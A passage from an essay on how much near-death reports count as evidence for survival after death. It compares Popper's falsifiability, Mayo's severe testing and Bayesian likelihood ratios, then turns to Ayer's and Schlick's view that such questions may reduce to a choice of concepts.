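Some philosophers of science would object to crediting a hypothesis with small gains. Karl Popper argued that confirming evidence is easy to find for anyone who looks for it. He wanted scientists to test a theory by a prediction that would probably fail if the theory were false. His favourite example was the solar eclipse of 1919. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight about twice as much as Newton's theory implied, and the measurements could easily have contradicted this prediction. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, which seemed able to explain anything a patient did.

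Popper proposed falsifiability as a test of whether a theory is scientific, not whether it has meaning, so he could allow that survival is a meaningful claim that living people cannot refute. But he would not have counted a near-death report alone as support for survival. Nobody would have given up the survival hypothesis if the patient had remembered nothing, so the interview did not test it. By contrast, the claim that patients can see the room from the ceiling could fail a hidden-target test.

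The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed a related view based on the error rates of statistical tests. On her account, data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. Suppose a researcher interviews 28 cardiac arrest survivors and announces that at least one had a near-death experience. If brain activity alone leads 15% of survivors to report one, the chance of at least one report among 28 is 99% even if there is no afterlife, so Mayo would not count this as a test of survival after death.

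A Bayesian reaches nearly the same verdict, because a risky or severe test is usually one in which success would have a high likelihood ratio. If survival after death raises the rate of reports to 20%, the chance of finding at least one report is 99.8%, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.01.

Bayesians and Mayo disagree about a single patient chosen at random. Her report has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, so a Bayesian counts it as slight evidence for survival. Mayo would not, because the interview had little chance of exposing the survival hypothesis if it were false. The patient would probably have nothing to report whether or not the hypothesis is true.

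Bayesians can answer by considering more patients. Suppose a hospital study interviews 1,000 survivors and 200 of them report near-death experiences. If the two predicted rates are right and the patients are independent, the combined ratio in favour of the higher rate is about 8,400. If the true rate were 15%, the chance of so many reports would be less than one in 10,000, so this is a severe test as well as strong Bayesian evidence. But the combined ratio is the product of 1,000 weak ratios, one for each patient, some above 1 and some below. If each patient provided no evidence, it is hard to see how all of them together could provide so much.

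Mayo can reply that the study as a whole tests the hypothesis, and that no one needs to score each patient. That position is consistent, and it is sensible for a journal editor deciding what to publish. It is less useful to someone who has heard one story and wants to know what to think, because the lack of a severe test does not settle whether the story should change her credence in survival.

Mayo's stronger objection is that raising a probability is too easy. A report that raises the probability of survival by a third may also raise by a third the probability of a combined claim, that people survive death and a teapot orbits Mars. Announcing evidence for the combined claim would be misleading. A Bayesian has to accept the increase, and can say only that the combined claim was extremely improbable and still is. Although this objection does not show that the small update is wrong, it is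 a good reason not to advertise one, because readers who hear that there is "evidence for an afterlife" will usually assume that it is strong enough to matter.

### When the evidence leaves only a choice of words

All these standards assume that survival is either true or false and that evidence could help show which. Ayer thought this assumption would fail in his imagined case of reincarnation, in which many people seem to remember the lives of the dead. By his standard, someone who claims to have been Cleopatra but knows much less about her than a competent ancient historian has not even made a sensible claim, because "forgetfulness in this context is literally death".

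Ayer thought that even if people met that standard, we would still have to choose between changing our concept of a person and changing our concept of memory. Borrowing a phrase from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, he wrote that there would be "no fact of the matter" about which choice was correct. He thought reincarnation would be, at most, "an attractive option".

Schlick illustrates this with a friend who asks to visit a country where the sky is three times as blue as in England. We can't grant his wish, because nobody has decided what "three times as blue" means. He can give it a meaning, perhaps in terms of how clear the air is, but he can't find one by looking at the sky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about identity in general. People developed their concepts for ordinary cases, and in a very unusual one they may have to extend the concept or admit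 that their question has no answer.

On Ayer's view, evidence could take someone from near certainty that such memories do not exist to near certainty that they do. She would then have no other credence to adjust, because "Cleopatra has come back" would make no further claim that could be true or false. Someone who believes in souls would disagree, because she thinks there is a further fact about whether Cleopatra's soul is in the new body. She can ask how probable it is that the soul is there, and whether the memories raise that probability.

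This problem affects only the inference from revived patients' reports to life after permanent death, not the patients themselves. Two people might agree about every report, how the brain works, and even which experiences will occur after a particular woman dies, but still disagree about whether she will have survived. If Ayer is right, a successful hidden-target test would not reduce their disagreement, because they would not be disagreeing about how probable anything is.
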